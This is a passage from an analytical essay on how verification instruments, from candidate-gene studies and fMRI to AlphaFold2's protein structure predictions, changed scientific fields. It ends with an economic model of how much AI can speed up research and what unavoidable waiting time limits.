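In the 1990s geneticists studying why some people become depressed could afford to test only a handful of DNA variants in a few hundred volunteers, so they picked "candidate genes" with a plausible biological link to depression. The favourite was a gene that helps recycle serotonin, a chemical messenger in the brain. In 2003 Avshalom Caspi and colleagues reported that people with a short version of this gene were more likely to become depressed after stressful events, and by 2018 their paper had more than 8,000 citations. But among 103 studies published between 2000 and 2009 on how candidate genes interact with people's circumstances, the median sample was only 345 people. In those studies, 96% of first reports of an effect were statistically significant, but only 27% of attempts to repeat one succeeded.

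Meanwhile, the cost of sequencing one human genome fell about 190,000-fold, from about $95 million in September 2001 to $500 in 2022, according to DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs*, which uses figures from the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI). A computer chip that doubled in capacity every two years would have improved about 1,300-fold over the same period. The steepest fall came in 2008, when sequencing centres switched to machines that read many short fragments at once. These machines cover each position in the genome about 30 times, compared with six before, and taking the most common reading at each position removes most of the errors.

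Geneticists discredited the candidate genes with genotyping arrays, which are cheaper than sequencing. An array is a chip that reads hundreds of thousands of positions in the genome where people are known to differ and skips the rest. With arrays, they could test the 18 most studied depression genes in samples of between 62,138 and 443,264 people. They found no clear evidence linking any of the variants to depression, either alone or in combination with stressful events, and as a group the 18 genes were no more strongly associated with depression than other genes. The strongest confirmed variant known at the time raised the odds of depression by only 4.4%. Reliably detecting an effect that small takes about 34,100 people, roughly a hundred times the median sample in the earlier studies, so most of those studies had little chance of finding a real effect.

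Even this check was slow to change what researchers published. Large genome-wide studies were casting doubt on candidate genes well before the 18-gene test appeared in 2019, but researchers kept publishing about those genes at much the same rate until at least 2016.

Cheap DNA sequencing has not reversed the hundredfold rise in the cost of a new drug, although drug discovery should have been among its main beneficiaries. Most of that rise, which Scannell and Bosley tried to explain, came before sequencing prices dropped in 2008, so cheap sequencing can't have caused it. In *Eroom’s Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, Scannell reports only a modest improvement after 2010. US approvals roughly doubled from their earlier 20 to 30 a year, partly because companies turned to rare diseases, so each new drug had fewer eligible patients. He thinks genetics helped with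 rare diseases, because when a single faulty gene causes a disease, researchers can often build a laboratory model of it that predicts fairly well what will happen in patients. The 2008 price drop probably didn't start the improvement, because drugs approved around 2011 had usually been in development for a decade.

For common diseases, companies can use DNA to identify possible drug targets, but they still have to find out whether acting on a target helps patients. Scannell argues that the best models for answering this now have little commercial use. Results in animals with bacterial infections or high blood pressure predicted well what would work in people, so companies found good drugs. The patents then expired, and the drugs became cheap generics that are hard to improve on. Generics now make up over 90% of US prescriptions. That leaves diseases such as advanced Alzheimer's, for which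 the models are poor.

Companies also have little reason to pay for better models. A patent protects a new molecule, but once a model has led to a mechanism that works in patients, competitors can use the mechanism for free. In 2018 about 1,500 cancer compounds were in human trials, selected with models that "nearly everyone involved believes to be inadequate". Scannell's argument also allows for a different explanation, which is that if old drugs are already good and cheap, fewer new ones will be worth developing, however well companies can test them.

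The $500 price of a genome also leaves out much of the work. NHGRI's *Cost Categories* shows that it covers labour, chemicals and machines but not quality control, assembling the sequence, identifying variants or interpreting the results. The steep fall in the price of reading DNA therefore doesn't show how much it costs to understand it.

### Brain imaging

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which dates from the early 1990s, tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of which parts of the brain are active. Before fMRI, researchers who wanted to link a mental ability to a place in the brain relied mostly on patients with brain injuries or on scans that required radioactive tracers. With a scanner, a university could now test an idea on healthy volunteers within months, for roughly $500 to $1,000 an hour. Psychologists and neuroscientists then published tens of thousands of studies.

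A scan divides the brain into small cubes, roughly 50,000 according to *Deficient approaches to human neuroimaging*, and researchers run a statistical test on each. At the usual 5% error rate, about 2,500 cubes would appear active even if none were. To deal with this, many studies set a first threshold for individual cubes, looked for clusters of neighbouring cubes that passed it, and calculated whether a cluster that large was likely to occur by chance.

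In 2016 Anders Eklund, Thomas Nichols and Hans Knutsson tested the calculation itself. They took publicly available scans of 499 healthy people resting in the scanner and analysed them as if the people had been performing a task, so any "activity" the software found had to be false. They ran about three million such analyses with the most popular packages. The false-positive rate should have been 5%, but with some settings it reached 70%.

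The result caused a long argument. *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping* replied that the cluster method fails only when researchers set a low first threshold, and that specialists already knew this. Mueller, Lepsien and colleagues, in their commentary *Cluster failure* (2017), pointed out that the results also depend heavily on how finely the software resamples the images. Both points limit the damage, but readers of older papers may not know that these settings matter. In a follow-up, *Cluster failure revisited* (2018), Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols estimated that at least 10% of fMRI studies had used the most problematic version of the method. The original test came more than twenty years after the first fMRI studies, even though it needed no new scanner, only a large stock of shared scans and someone willing to analyse them.

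The other weakness was sample size. A typical imaging study had about 25 participants. *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals* (Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues, 2022) used data from about 50,000 people to look for links between differences in people's brains and their mental abilities or psychiatric symptoms. About 99% of the links had correlations weaker than about 0.06, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, and the largest that held up in new data was 0.16.

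Small studies cannot reliably detect a correlation as weak as 0.06. With 25 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.4 to count as statistically significant. If the true value is 0.06, every significant result exaggerates its size at least sixfold, and some will have the wrong sign. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.06, a study needs about 2,200 people, and more if it tests many parts of the brain at once. At $1,000 per person, scanning them would cost over $2 million.

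Spisak, Bingel and Wager argue in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes* (2023) that researchers don't always need thousands of people, because models that combine signals from across the whole brain can work with fewer. Kang, Seidlitz and colleagues found in *Study design features increase replicability in brain-wide association studies* (2024) that better design also helps, for example choosing participants who differ more from one another. Burns, Fracasso and Rousselet showed in *Bias in data-driven replicability analysis of univariate brain-wide association studies* (2025) that drawing repeated samples from a large dataset, a method for estimating how many people a study needs, can give misleading error rates when the samples are nearly as big as the dataset.

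fMRI is good at finding which brain area responds when a person sees a face or moves a hand, because those effects are large and show up in individuals. In Greenwald's view, fMRI evidence also helped settle the long dispute about mental images. The problems arose when researchers used the same scanners to study much smaller differences between people.

### Five conditions

These cases suggest that an instrument's effect on a field depends on five conditions.

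| Condition | Meaning | Supporting case | Complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability of the verdict | How often the check gives the right answer | Radiocarbon before and after calibration; brain imaging | Even uncalibrated radiocarbon was better than matching pots |
| Cost per check | Money, labour and material for one verdict | Genotyping, which made samples of hundreds of thousands affordable | Drug companies' laboratory tests got cheaper too, with little to show for it |
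| Checking delay | Time between having a candidate answer and knowing whether it is right | The telescope (one clear night) against drug trials (years) | Brain scans are quick |
| Coverage | Share of the field's important questions that the instrument can settle | The telescope, on Ptolemy but not on the Earth's motion; the microscope, on what is present but not on what causes disease | Coverage can grow, as it did when Koch combined the microscope with experiments on mice |
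| Next bottleneck | The step that limits the pace once checking is easier | Tuberculosis, with a known cause in 1882 and a drug in the 1940s; drug discovery after cheap DNA | In prehistory, a reliable date was often most of the answer |

Of the five factors, reliability has the best evidence, because radiocarbon allows a comparison within a single field. Between the mid-1950s and the early 1970s, archaeologists asked much the same questions with much the same equipment, and the main change was that they could convert radiocarbon readings into correct dates. Cost is harder to separate from reliability. Cheap genotyping mattered because researchers could afford to include enough volunteers to get trustworthy results, whereas in brain imaging scanner time was too expensive for that. The evidence on delay is thin. Drug discovery is the only field here with really slow checks, and it has several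 other problems, so the case that delay matters rests more on calculating the years lost to slow checks than on this history.

Good scores on four conditions don't seem to make up for a very bad score on another. In 1677, looking through a microscope was quick and fairly cheap, and there was plenty to discover, but most people couldn't get a reliable image.

Five cases can prove very little, though, and these five are famous because they make good stories. If someone rated each case "good" or "bad" on some condition by tossing a coin, the ratings would match all five outcomes one time in 32. With five conditions to choose from, the chance that at least one would match perfectly is 15%, and with twenty it is 47%. Real ratings are worse than coin tosses in one respect, because the person making them already knows the outcomes.

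Other conditions might explain the same history. In 1610 astronomers had rival theories that made different predictions about Venus, so they knew what an observation would mean. Doctors in 1677 had no theory about which microbes were harmful. Perhaps an instrument speeds up a field only when researchers already have a good theory to test with it. Commercial incentives could be another condition, if Scannell is right about drug models. The five conditions are best treated as hypotheses and tested on cases that weren't used to form them.

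### What if the instrument is in dispute?

All five conditions assume that researchers can tell whether an instrument's results are reliable. The sociologist Harry Collins argued in *Changing Order* (1985) that at the frontier of a science they often can't. To find out whether something exists, researchers need a detector that works. But the obvious way to test the detector is to see whether it gives the right answer, which nobody knows yet. Collins called this problem the experimenter's regress. Grew faced it in 1677, when he looked for Leeuwenhoek's animals and saw nothing. He couldn't tell from that alone whether the animals were imaginary or his microscope was poor.

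Collins's main example was the physicist Joseph Weber, who tried to detect gravitational waves, tiny distortions of space, by measuring vibrations in aluminium cylinders about a metre and a half long. In 1969 Weber reported that detectors in Maryland and near Chicago had responded at the same moments. Other groups built similar detectors and found nothing. Each side could blame the other's equipment. Some physicists tried to settle the matter by giving the cylinders small electrical kicks of known strength, which the rival detectors registered better than Weber's did. Weber objected that real gravitational waves might not resemble the kicks. By the mid-1970s nearly everyone except Weber had rejected his results, and Collins concluded that the experiments alone could not have forced them to. In his account, physicists' opinions of one another's competence helped end the debate.

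The philosopher Allan Franklin replied in 1994 that the critics had better grounds than that. The critics had run their data through Weber's method of analysis as well as their own and still found nothing, and they had found an error in one of his computer programs. Weber had also reported matching signals between his detector and another group's, but the recordings he compared were more than four hours apart because of a mix-up over time zones. A method that finds matches between unrelated stretches of noise is unreliable whether or not gravitational waves exist, which breaks the loop. Franklin has the stronger argument in this case, but Collins is still right that calibration involves judgement, because someone has to decide whether the test signal is enough like the real one.

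Later gravitational-wave researchers took calibration much further. In 2010 a few members of the LIGO project secretly added a fake signal to the data. Their colleagues found it and had a paper ready before they learned it was fake. LIGO detected a real wave in 2015. In 2017 it detected two neutron stars colliding, and a satellite recorded a burst of gamma rays from the same part of the sky 1.7 seconds after the wave signal ended. The satellite works on entirely different principles, so the same error was very unlikely to have affected both instruments.

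Thermometers pose an even harder version of the problem, which the philosopher Hasok Chang examines in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). A mercury thermometer is accurate only if mercury expands evenly as it warms. Checking that seems to require measuring the true temperature with a thermometer already known to be accurate. The first scientists to face this problem had no such thermometer and no accepted theory of heat.

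In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault found a way to make progress without either. He reasoned that different thermometers of a good type should at least agree with one another. He compared mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass and found that they disagreed at high temperatures. Air thermometers agreed much better, even when he filled them to different densities. This gave him a good reason to reject mercury as the standard for high temperatures without knowing any true temperature. It did not show that air thermometers were correct, since they could all have been wrong in the same way. Chang describes the longer history as repeated correction. People began with their sense of hot and cold, used it to build crude instruments, and then trusted the instruments enough to correct their senses.

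The earlier cases fit this pattern. In 1610 Martin Horky, a critic of Galileo, complained that the telescope worked wonders on Earth but deceived people in the sky. People could check what it showed of a distant building by walking up to the building, but they couldn't check what it showed of Jupiter that way. Santini, Harriot and the Jesuits helped answer this objection by seeing the same moons through telescopes Galileo hadn't made. Tree rings provided an independent check on radiocarbon dating, because counting rings doesn't depend on how carbon decays. The scans of idle volunteers that Eklund used provided a check on brain imaging, because everyone knew in advance that the correct result was no effect.

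Researchers can calibrate an instrument only against known answers or independent methods, and some fields have few of either. The best way to check whether an animal model of Alzheimer's disease predicts what will happen in patients would be to test it on a range of drugs that work well in people and a range that don't. Researchers have plenty of drugs that don't work well in people, but almost none that do.

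## What did AI protein structure prediction change in biology?

Researchers who study protein shapes had a large stock of known answers, which Alzheimer's researchers lack. They spent decades collecting it, and from 1994 they ran a regular blind contest for prediction methods. In the 2020 contest, AlphaFold2, an AI system trained on that stock, came close to matching laboratory measurements. This is the clearest case so far of AI following a verification instrument. AlphaFold2's effects are also unusually easy to measure, because hundreds of thousands of its predictions became free to everyone in July 2021.

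### An archive and a blind contest

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does and which drugs can attach to it. Biologists can cheaply work out a protein's amino acid sequence from DNA. Measuring its shape can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more, so fewer than 0.1% of the hundreds of millions of known proteins have a measured structure. The protein folding problem is to predict the shape from the sequence alone. A computer can't try every possibility because, by the biophysicist Cyrus Levinthal's 1969 estimate, even a small protein of 100 amino acids has about 10⁴⁷ possible shapes. Checking ten trillion a second would take about 3 × 10²⁶ years.

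The known answers are in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive started in the early 1970s. Since the 1990s, researchers have had to deposit a structure there to publish a paper about it (Hill and Stein, 2026, *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*). The archive holds about 130,000 different protein structures. At $100,000 each, they would have cost about $13 billion to measure. Wei would call this front-loading, although the biologists mostly wanted to understand particular proteins, not to build a test for computers.

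The contest, called the Critical Assessment of protein Structure Prediction (CASP), takes place every two years. Teams receive only the amino acid sequences of proteins whose measured structures are still unpublished. According to *Blind Evaluation of Hybrid Protein Structure Analysis Methods based on Cross-Linking*, the assessors don't know which team made which prediction.

Assessors lay each predicted structure over the measured one as closely as they can and calculate a score called the global distance test, or GDT. The formula, as set out in *Recent Progress of Protein Tertiary Structure Prediction*, is

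GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

where P₁ is the percentage of amino acids within 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of their measured position, P₂ the percentage within 2 ångströms, and so on. A prediction with 70% of its amino acids within 1 ångström, 90% within 2, 98% within 4 and all of them within 8 scores 89.5. CASP's assessors had long treated 90 as equivalent to experimental accuracy.

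Through 2016 the winning team's average score rarely passed 40. Google DeepMind entered the first version of AlphaFold in 2018 and averaged nearly 60. In 2020 AlphaFold2 averaged nearly 90, and John Moult, who founded the contest, said the problem was solved "in some sense". Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work.

*How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026) reports that DeepMind trained AlphaFold2 on about 170,000 measured structures from the archive. AlphaFold2 also used the sequences of related proteins from many species, because two amino acids that are far apart in the chain but tend to mutate together probably touch in the folded protein. During training, a computer could compare each predicted shape with the measured one, which gives much more detailed feedback than the single score an attempt receives in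 reinforcement learning. The contest gave outsiders good reason to believe the result straight away, because nobody had published the target structures and AlphaFold2 could not have memorised them.

Protein structure prediction had both a large archive of solved structures and a trusted test, so we can't tell from its history how much progress it would have made with the test alone. A field with an equally good test but only a few hundred solved examples might still not have had a similar breakthrough.

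### Why laboratories kept measuring structures

In July 2021 DeepMind released AlphaFold2's code and 365,000 predicted structures, and a year later the free database covered more than 200 million proteins. Hill and Stein counted the new experimental structures added to the archive from 2017 to early 2024, a total of 61,638 after they removed near-duplicates and Covid proteins, and found that the rate hardly changed after the release. More than 60% of the deposits near the end of the period used data from after the release, so laboratories weren't just finishing old projects. *Cell*, *Nature* and *Science* also kept publishing experimental structures at a similar rate.

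Laboratories also did not switch to measuring the proteins that AlphaFold2 predicts badly. AlphaFold2 gives each prediction a confidence score from 0 to 100, and the average score for the proteins that laboratories chose to measure fell by only one point. Jiarui Qian found a shift away from the best-predicted proteins within narrow classes, but it is too small to show up in the overall average.

Many structural biologists argue that predictions are useful but can't fully replace experiments. Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared about 100 predictions with experimental results and estimated that 10% of the amino acids AlphaFold2 had placed with very high confidence were meaningfully out of place. AlphaFold2 also usually predicts a protein's default shape, but a biologist may need its shape when a drug or another protein is attached. Hill and Stein also consider whether structural biologists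 keep doing experiments because that is what they are good at. Top journals continue to publish this work, but that is only weak evidence against the explanation because the journals rely on the same specialists to judge the papers.

Predictions did make experiments easier. About three-quarters of the structures came from X-ray crystallography, in which researchers grow a crystal of the protein, fire X-rays at it and work out the protein's shape from the resulting pattern. For that last step they usually start from the known structure of a similar protein, a shortcut called molecular replacement. As a rule of thumb, the two proteins need to share at least 30% of their sequence. After July 2021, researchers could start from a prediction instead. Among proteins with no measured relative, use of the shortcut rose by 21 percentage points, from just under 50%. By early 2024, AlphaFold predictions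 were the starting point in more than half the cases where researchers used the shortcut on a protein without a close measured relative and reported what they started from. They still had to grow the crystals, which may be why an easier last step didn't lead to more structures overall.

### Basic research and drug research

Many biologists use protein structures without ever measuring one. To study them, Hill and Stein took 546,646 proteins from Swiss-Prot, a database in which expert curators link each protein to the important papers about it. About 8% of these proteins already had a measured structure in July 2021, so predictions added little to what biologists knew about them. For the other 92%, AlphaFold2 supplied a structure for the first time. The comparison is a difference-in-differences, like the Kinect study, but it uses proportions because the solved proteins started with at least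 nine times as many papers each:

relative change = (unsolved after ÷ unsolved before) ÷ (solved after ÷ solved before) − 1

The counts exclude papers that report structures. On the simplest count, their estimates imply that yearly papers on solved proteins fell by 39% from 2022 onwards, while papers on unsolved proteins fell by 29%. Papers on unsolved proteins therefore rose by 16% relative to papers on solved ones (0.71 ÷ 0.61 − 1). Both groups probably fell because curators take time to add recent papers. Other ways of counting papers that cover several proteins raise the relative increase to as much as 25%, and for 2024 alone it was between 35% and 40%. Attention shifted towards the newly covered proteins, but these figures don't establish that biologists did more research in total.

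A zebrafish study illustrates the shift. Andrea Pauli's laboratory knew that a protein called Bouncer, on the surface of the egg, was essential for fertilisation, but not how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold predicted the structure of Tmem81, a protein with no known role in reproduction. The prediction helped the team guess that Tmem81 and two other sperm proteins formed a complex that recognised Bouncer. They tested the idea with further experiments and published the findings in *Cell* in 2024.

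It is unclear how much of the shift AlphaFold2 caused. Before 2021, research on solved and previously unsolved proteins was changing at similar rates. By 2024, papers on previously unsolved proteins cited AlphaFold about 50% more often than papers on solved ones. But only about 2% of all the papers cited it, far too few to produce a 35% rise unless many researchers used predictions without citing them. Hill and Stein acknowledge that researchers may under-cite AlphaFold. They also compared small proteins on either side of the database's minimum length of 15 amino acids. Research grew faster on those just above the cutoff than on those just below it, which supports the direction of the effect. But the estimate for 2024 ranges from a doubling to a 200-fold rise, so it gives almost no information about the effect's size.

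The study measured drug research using ChEMBL, a public database of tests of whether small molecules act on particular proteins, which is an early step in finding a drug. The number of tests on newly covered proteins rose by 2% relative to the others, but the margin of error runs from a fall of about 22% to a rise of about 34%. The data so far show no clear increase in drug research on these proteins, but they can't rule out one as large as the average increase in basic research. ChEMBL also misses much of the testing that companies do in private.

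Hill and Stein doubt that biologists had already measured most of the proteins that make good drug targets, because by one estimate as many as 4,500 proteins are suitable targets and approved drugs act on only about 15% of them. They think it more likely that a structure is of little use to a drug company until someone has worked out what the protein does in a disease. Researchers already knew that HIV needed a particular enzyme to reproduce when they solved the enzyme's structure in 1989, and the first drug to block it won approval in 1995. For many of the newly covered proteins, nobody knows yet whether blocking them would help a patient.

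In Kellogg Insight's *What Happens When AI Transforms a Specialized Field Overnight?* (2026), Hill says that fully automating any single task would have no meaningful effect on the rate of drug discovery. His data can't support such a broad claim because they cover only one early step over three years.

### Did AlphaFold2 widen the search?

Other studies of the same archive reached conclusions that seem to conflict. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, found that researchers who cited AlphaFold2 submitted about 45% more experimental structures than similar structural biologists who hadn't, but published only 2.5% more papers. For whole laboratories, the full report from the Innovation Growth Lab (2025) gives increases of 27% in all structures and 44% in first structures of a protein.

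These figures are compatible with a flat total. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, found that 20.5% of the structures deposited in 2024 came from papers citing AlphaFold2. If the researchers who wrote those papers produced 45% more structures than they would have otherwise, the total would be only about 7% higher, which is easy to miss in quarterly counts.

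The 45% may also overstate AlphaFold2's effect on its users. The comparison matches researchers on publication history, discipline and location, but a laboratory about to study a difficult protein has a particular reason to adopt AlphaFold2. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson show that users of other leading methods had much smaller gains or none, so general enthusiasm for new methods can't fully explain the result, but they can't rule out reasons specific to AlphaFold2.

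Sun and colleagues measured how often structural biologists studied new proteins. They counted a protein as new if the archive had no earlier structure for any protein in its group, whose members share about 70% of their sequence. The share of new proteins had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year. After AlphaFold2's release it stopped falling, and by late 2024 it was 4.4 points above the old trend. The change was concentrated among papers that cited AlphaFold2 and proteins whose structures it predicted with confidence. They also found that the wider biomedical literature shifted towards genes without measured structures, which agrees with Hill and Stein. Their estimate assumes that the decline would have continued in a straight line, and they acknowledge that laboratories reopening after Covid could have contributed to the change.

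Mohnen and Gans reached nearly the opposite conclusion about experiments. They compared proteins by how much of their structure AlphaFold2 predicts with confidence. After the release, fully covered proteins gained 41% more new structures than they would have with no coverage, and those that already had a structure gained 64% more. First structures of unsolved proteins did not increase, and the proteins that were newly solved tended to be close relatives of solved ones. Structures showing a known protein in a new shape rose by 41%, while structures with a new type of fold fell by 62%. Mohnen and Gans worry about later AI systems learning from an archive that has become more detailed but is gaining fewer unfamiliar proteins.

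| Study | Publisher and funding | Comparison | Result for experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hill and Stein | National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER); no funder on the title page | The whole field before and after July 2021 | Total almost unchanged |
| Ampudia Vicente and Richardson | Innovation Growth Lab; support from Google DeepMind | Researchers who cited AlphaFold2 and similar ones who didn't | About 45% more structures |
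| Sun and colleagues | Preprint on bioRxiv; no funder listed | The field and its own earlier trend | Share of new proteins stopped falling |
| Mohnen and Gans | NBER conference paper; Canada's Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council | Proteins with good and poor predictions | 41% more structures, but no rise in first ones |

DeepMind funded the study that reports large gains for AlphaFold2's users, which is a reason for some caution about the result. But Ampudia Vicente and Richardson's lab kept full control of the methods, analysis and report, and comparing users with non-users would tend to produce a high figure whoever paid for the study.

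Differences in method explain much of the disagreement. The 41% is a gap between well-predicted and poorly predicted proteins, so it is compatible with a flat total. Comparing proteins within the same years also can't detect a change that affected all of them equally. The studies define "new" differently as well. If a protein shares half its sequence with one that biologists have already solved, Sun and colleagues count it as new, while Mohnen and Gans would say it fills in a region near existing knowledge.

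The findings on confidently predicted proteins are harder to reconcile. Sun and colleagues find that the decline in new targets stopped among these proteins, whereas Mohnen and Gans find effort going into ones that biologists already know. Mohnen and Gans's checks suggest that part of the fall in first structures began before AlphaFold2. The evidence for a turn to less familiar proteins is therefore stronger for biologists who use structures than for researchers who measure them.

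### What a forecaster could have known in 2016

By 2016 the folding problem met several of the five conditions from the earlier cases. Experimental structures were a mostly reliable standard for checking predictions, and once a laboratory had measured one, a computer could score any number of predictions against it with little extra effort. A forecaster could reasonably have named structure prediction as one of the first tasks in biology that AI would solve, but the date would have been much harder to guess. CASP had been running for 22 years with slow progress, and the 2020 result shocked even people who followed the contest closely.

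The forecast would also have had to name the task, not the field, because the gain shrank at each step away from the task that CASP could check. Predicting a structure used to take months of work, and now researchers can download the prediction for free. Basic research shifted towards the newly covered proteins by 16 to 25%, while early drug research on them changed little, if at all. These measures aren't directly comparable, so they don't show how much the gain shrinks at each step, but a forecaster should expect AI to have a much smaller effect on a field than on the task within it that is easiest to check.

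CASP has moved closer to the questions that matter for drugs. Its 2024 round covered proteins with more than one shape and proteins bound to small molecules (Kryshtafovych, Milostan and colleagues, 2025, *Updates to the CASP Infrastructure in 2024*). If the history of folding is a guide, AI should improve at these tasks well before it has a clear effect on the number of new drugs.

It is too early to tell whether the gain for drug research is small or just delayed. A new drug usually takes 10 to 15 years to develop, so approvals could not yet reflect predictions from 2021. Early laboratory tests should show an effect sooner. According to Hill and Stein, by 2024 papers on how proteins relate to disease had shifted by at least 60% towards proteins newly covered by the predictions. If drug companies were waiting for that research, the number of tests on those proteins should start to rise within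 a few years. If it is still flat in the early 2030s, a shortage of structures probably wasn't holding drug research back.

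## How can the historical record be turned into a forecast?

AlphaFold2 made one task almost effortless but changed the work around it much less. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) models how much gains on some tasks advance a whole field. His model leaves out waiting time, which needs a separate calculation. Together, the model and this calculation link the five conditions from the earlier cases to a predicted order of fields.

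### Research as a set of tasks

Jones treats research in any field as a set of tasks, such as forming a hypothesis, growing cells or analysing data. People can do all of these tasks, and machines can do some. A machine here means anything from a microscope or centrifuge to an AI system, so the same equations cover old instruments and AI. Three quantities determine how much the machines help.

- γ (gamma) is the share of tasks that machines do, from 0 to 1.
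- C is the machines' cost advantage. If C is 100, a dollar spent on machines buys on average 100 times as much work on those tasks as a dollar spent on people.
- θ (theta), which is below 0, sets the strength of bottlenecks. The further below 0 it is, the less a surplus of one kind of work can make up for a shortage of another.

A laboratory with a fixed budget D divides it between tasks so as to make the fastest progress. Jones gives the result in his equation 8, which simplifies to

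rate of progress = k × D / [γ(μ/M)^a + (1 − γ)(w/H)^a]^(1/a)

where μ/M is the cost of a unit of work by machine, w/H is the cost of a unit of work by a person, and a is shorthand for θ/(θ − 1). The factor k covers everything that doesn't depend on who does the work, including whether discoveries get harder as a field advances.

If people do everything, γ is 0 and the whole denominator comes to w/H. Dividing the general rate by this all-human rate gives S, the speed-up per research dollar. C is w/H divided by μ/M, so the formula reduces to

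S = [γC^(−a) + 1 − γ]^(−1/a)

If C = 100 and θ = −1, then a = 1/2 and C^(−a) = 0.1. When machines do half the tasks, the bracket is 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.55, and S is 1/0.55², or about 3.3. The table below repeats the calculation for larger shares. It also covers strict bottlenecks, where a surplus of one kind of work cannot make up for a shortage of another. This is the limit as θ falls towards minus infinity and a approaches 1.

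| Share of tasks machines do (γ) | S if θ = −1 and C = 100 | S with strict bottlenecks and C = 100 | S if θ = −1 and machines cost nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 12.8 | 4.8 | 25 |
| 0.95 | 47.6 | 16.8 | 400 |

The last column shows why even free, unlimited machine work has a limited effect. Suppose machines do half the tasks for free. The laboratory moves its whole budget to the other half, so people do twice as much of each remaining task. Under strict bottlenecks, progress only doubles. With θ at −1, it doubles again, for a total of 4, because the unlimited machine work partly makes up for the scarce human work. The strict formula is the same as Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to calculate how much extra processors speed up a program when some of its steps can't run in parallel. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same law to people working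 with AI agents.

Raising γ from 0.5 to 0.8 therefore helps a field far more than making its existing machines free. Better machines matter much more once machines do nearly everything. With θ at −1, raising C from 100 to 10,000 increases S by 19% when γ is 0.5, but almost sixfold when γ is 0.95. Weather forecasting is close to the γ = 0.95 case, because computers were producing the forecasts long before AI. *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier* (2026) describes this pattern in Earth and space sciences that rely on simulation, where AI often matches or improves on older methods at a much lower cost.

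S measures progress relative to a world without research machines, but every modern field already has some. A field that moves from γ = 0.5 to 0.8 speeds up by a factor of 12.8/3.3, or about 3.9. Jones makes a similar adjustment when he asks what a tenfold acceleration would take. If machines account for a third of research spending today and θ is −1, AI would have to take over about half of the tasks that people still do, no matter how well it does the tasks that machines already do.

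The value of θ is the least certain part. Jones relies on a 2019 study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which covered hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found θ below 0 in all of them, with a median of about −1. But that study looked at variation in the people on a team, and machines may combine differently. In his talk *AI in Research & Development*, Jones (2026) also points out that statistical software does in seconds a calculation that would take an economist a lifetime, yet economics doesn't seem to have sped up tenfold, though he admits that it is hard to say how to measure this. It is safer to treat the θ = −1 and strict columns as two plausible cases than to rely on either one alone.

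### How an instrument for checking raises γ

Checking is one of the tasks, so automating it raises γ. Suppose machines do half the tasks in a field, and people checking the results by hand makes up another 30%. An instrument that automates all of this checking raises γ from 0.5 to 0.8. If it is also 100 times cheaper than people, S rises from 3.3 to 12.8, or from 2.0 to 4.8 with strict bottlenecks.

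It may also let researchers give AI tasks that they had been doing themselves. Jones notes that a student who gets 98% on a mathematics test has done very well, but a rocket with 2% of its parts faulty will probably fail. If an AI is right 98% of the time at each step and a project has 50 steps, the chance of no errors is only 36%. A researcher who can't easily find the errors has good reason to do many of the steps personally. Jones suggests in a footnote that AI systems able to verify their own work could therefore take on a greater share of research.

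Laboratory science is a harder case. In most uses of machine learning, making the prediction is the expensive part, but *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) points out that in science, testing a prediction by experiment usually costs far more than making it. Cheaper predictions don't reduce the cost of those experiments.

The model includes four of the five historical conditions. Reliability and coverage determine how much checking researchers can hand over, and so how far γ rises. Cost per check affects C. The next bottleneck is part of the 1 − γ that people still have to do. The model omits checking delay because it includes dollar costs but not elapsed time.

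### What a budget cannot buy

Some steps take a fixed time however much money a laboratory has. If a share s of a project's calendar time is unavoidable waiting, and everything else becomes instant, the project still takes s times as long as before. The speed-up is therefore at most 1/s, so a project that spends a quarter of its time waiting can run at most four times as fast.

Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, work through a 36-month biomedical project. It has 24 months of thinking and writing and 12 months of laboratory work, of which 3 are biological waiting, for example while cells grow. They assume that very advanced AI speeds up the thinking 100-fold and the compressible laboratory work 25-fold:

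24/100 + 9/25 + 3 = 3.6 months

The project runs ten times faster, and the 3 months of waiting go from 8% of its duration to 83%. Even if AI did all the other work instantly, the project would run only 12 times faster. The 100-fold and 25-fold figures come from the high end of published claims about particular tasks. Seven of the eight senior biomedical researchers whom Hebenstreit and colleagues consulted thought the estimate for carrying out experiments was too high.

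Drug development involves much more waiting. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an average of 10.8 years for the three phases of human trials of a cancer drug. If the whole process takes 15 years, an AI that found the right molecule immediately would speed it up by a factor of less than 1.4. Some of the trial time is avoidable, because part of it is spent recruiting patients and getting approvals. If half were avoidable, the maximum speedup would be a factor of 2.8.

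The 1/s limit applies to how long one project takes, but a field can still produce more by running more projects or choosing better ones. Fewer than 5% of cancer drugs get through all three phases of clinical trials. An AI that doubled this rate would double the number of successful drugs without shortening any trial, but the extra drugs would take about a decade to appear.

Some waits that look unavoidable can be shortened. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite an automated materials laboratory that reportedly cut a heating step from 2–6 hours to 10 minutes. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, listed the speed of the outside world among the main limits on what very intelligent AI could do, along with missing data, the inherent unpredictability of some systems, human rules and habits, and the laws of physics. But he expected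 AI to gradually find ways around many of these limits, for instance by inventing laboratory tests to replace experiments on live animals.

### Eight fields at the end of 2024

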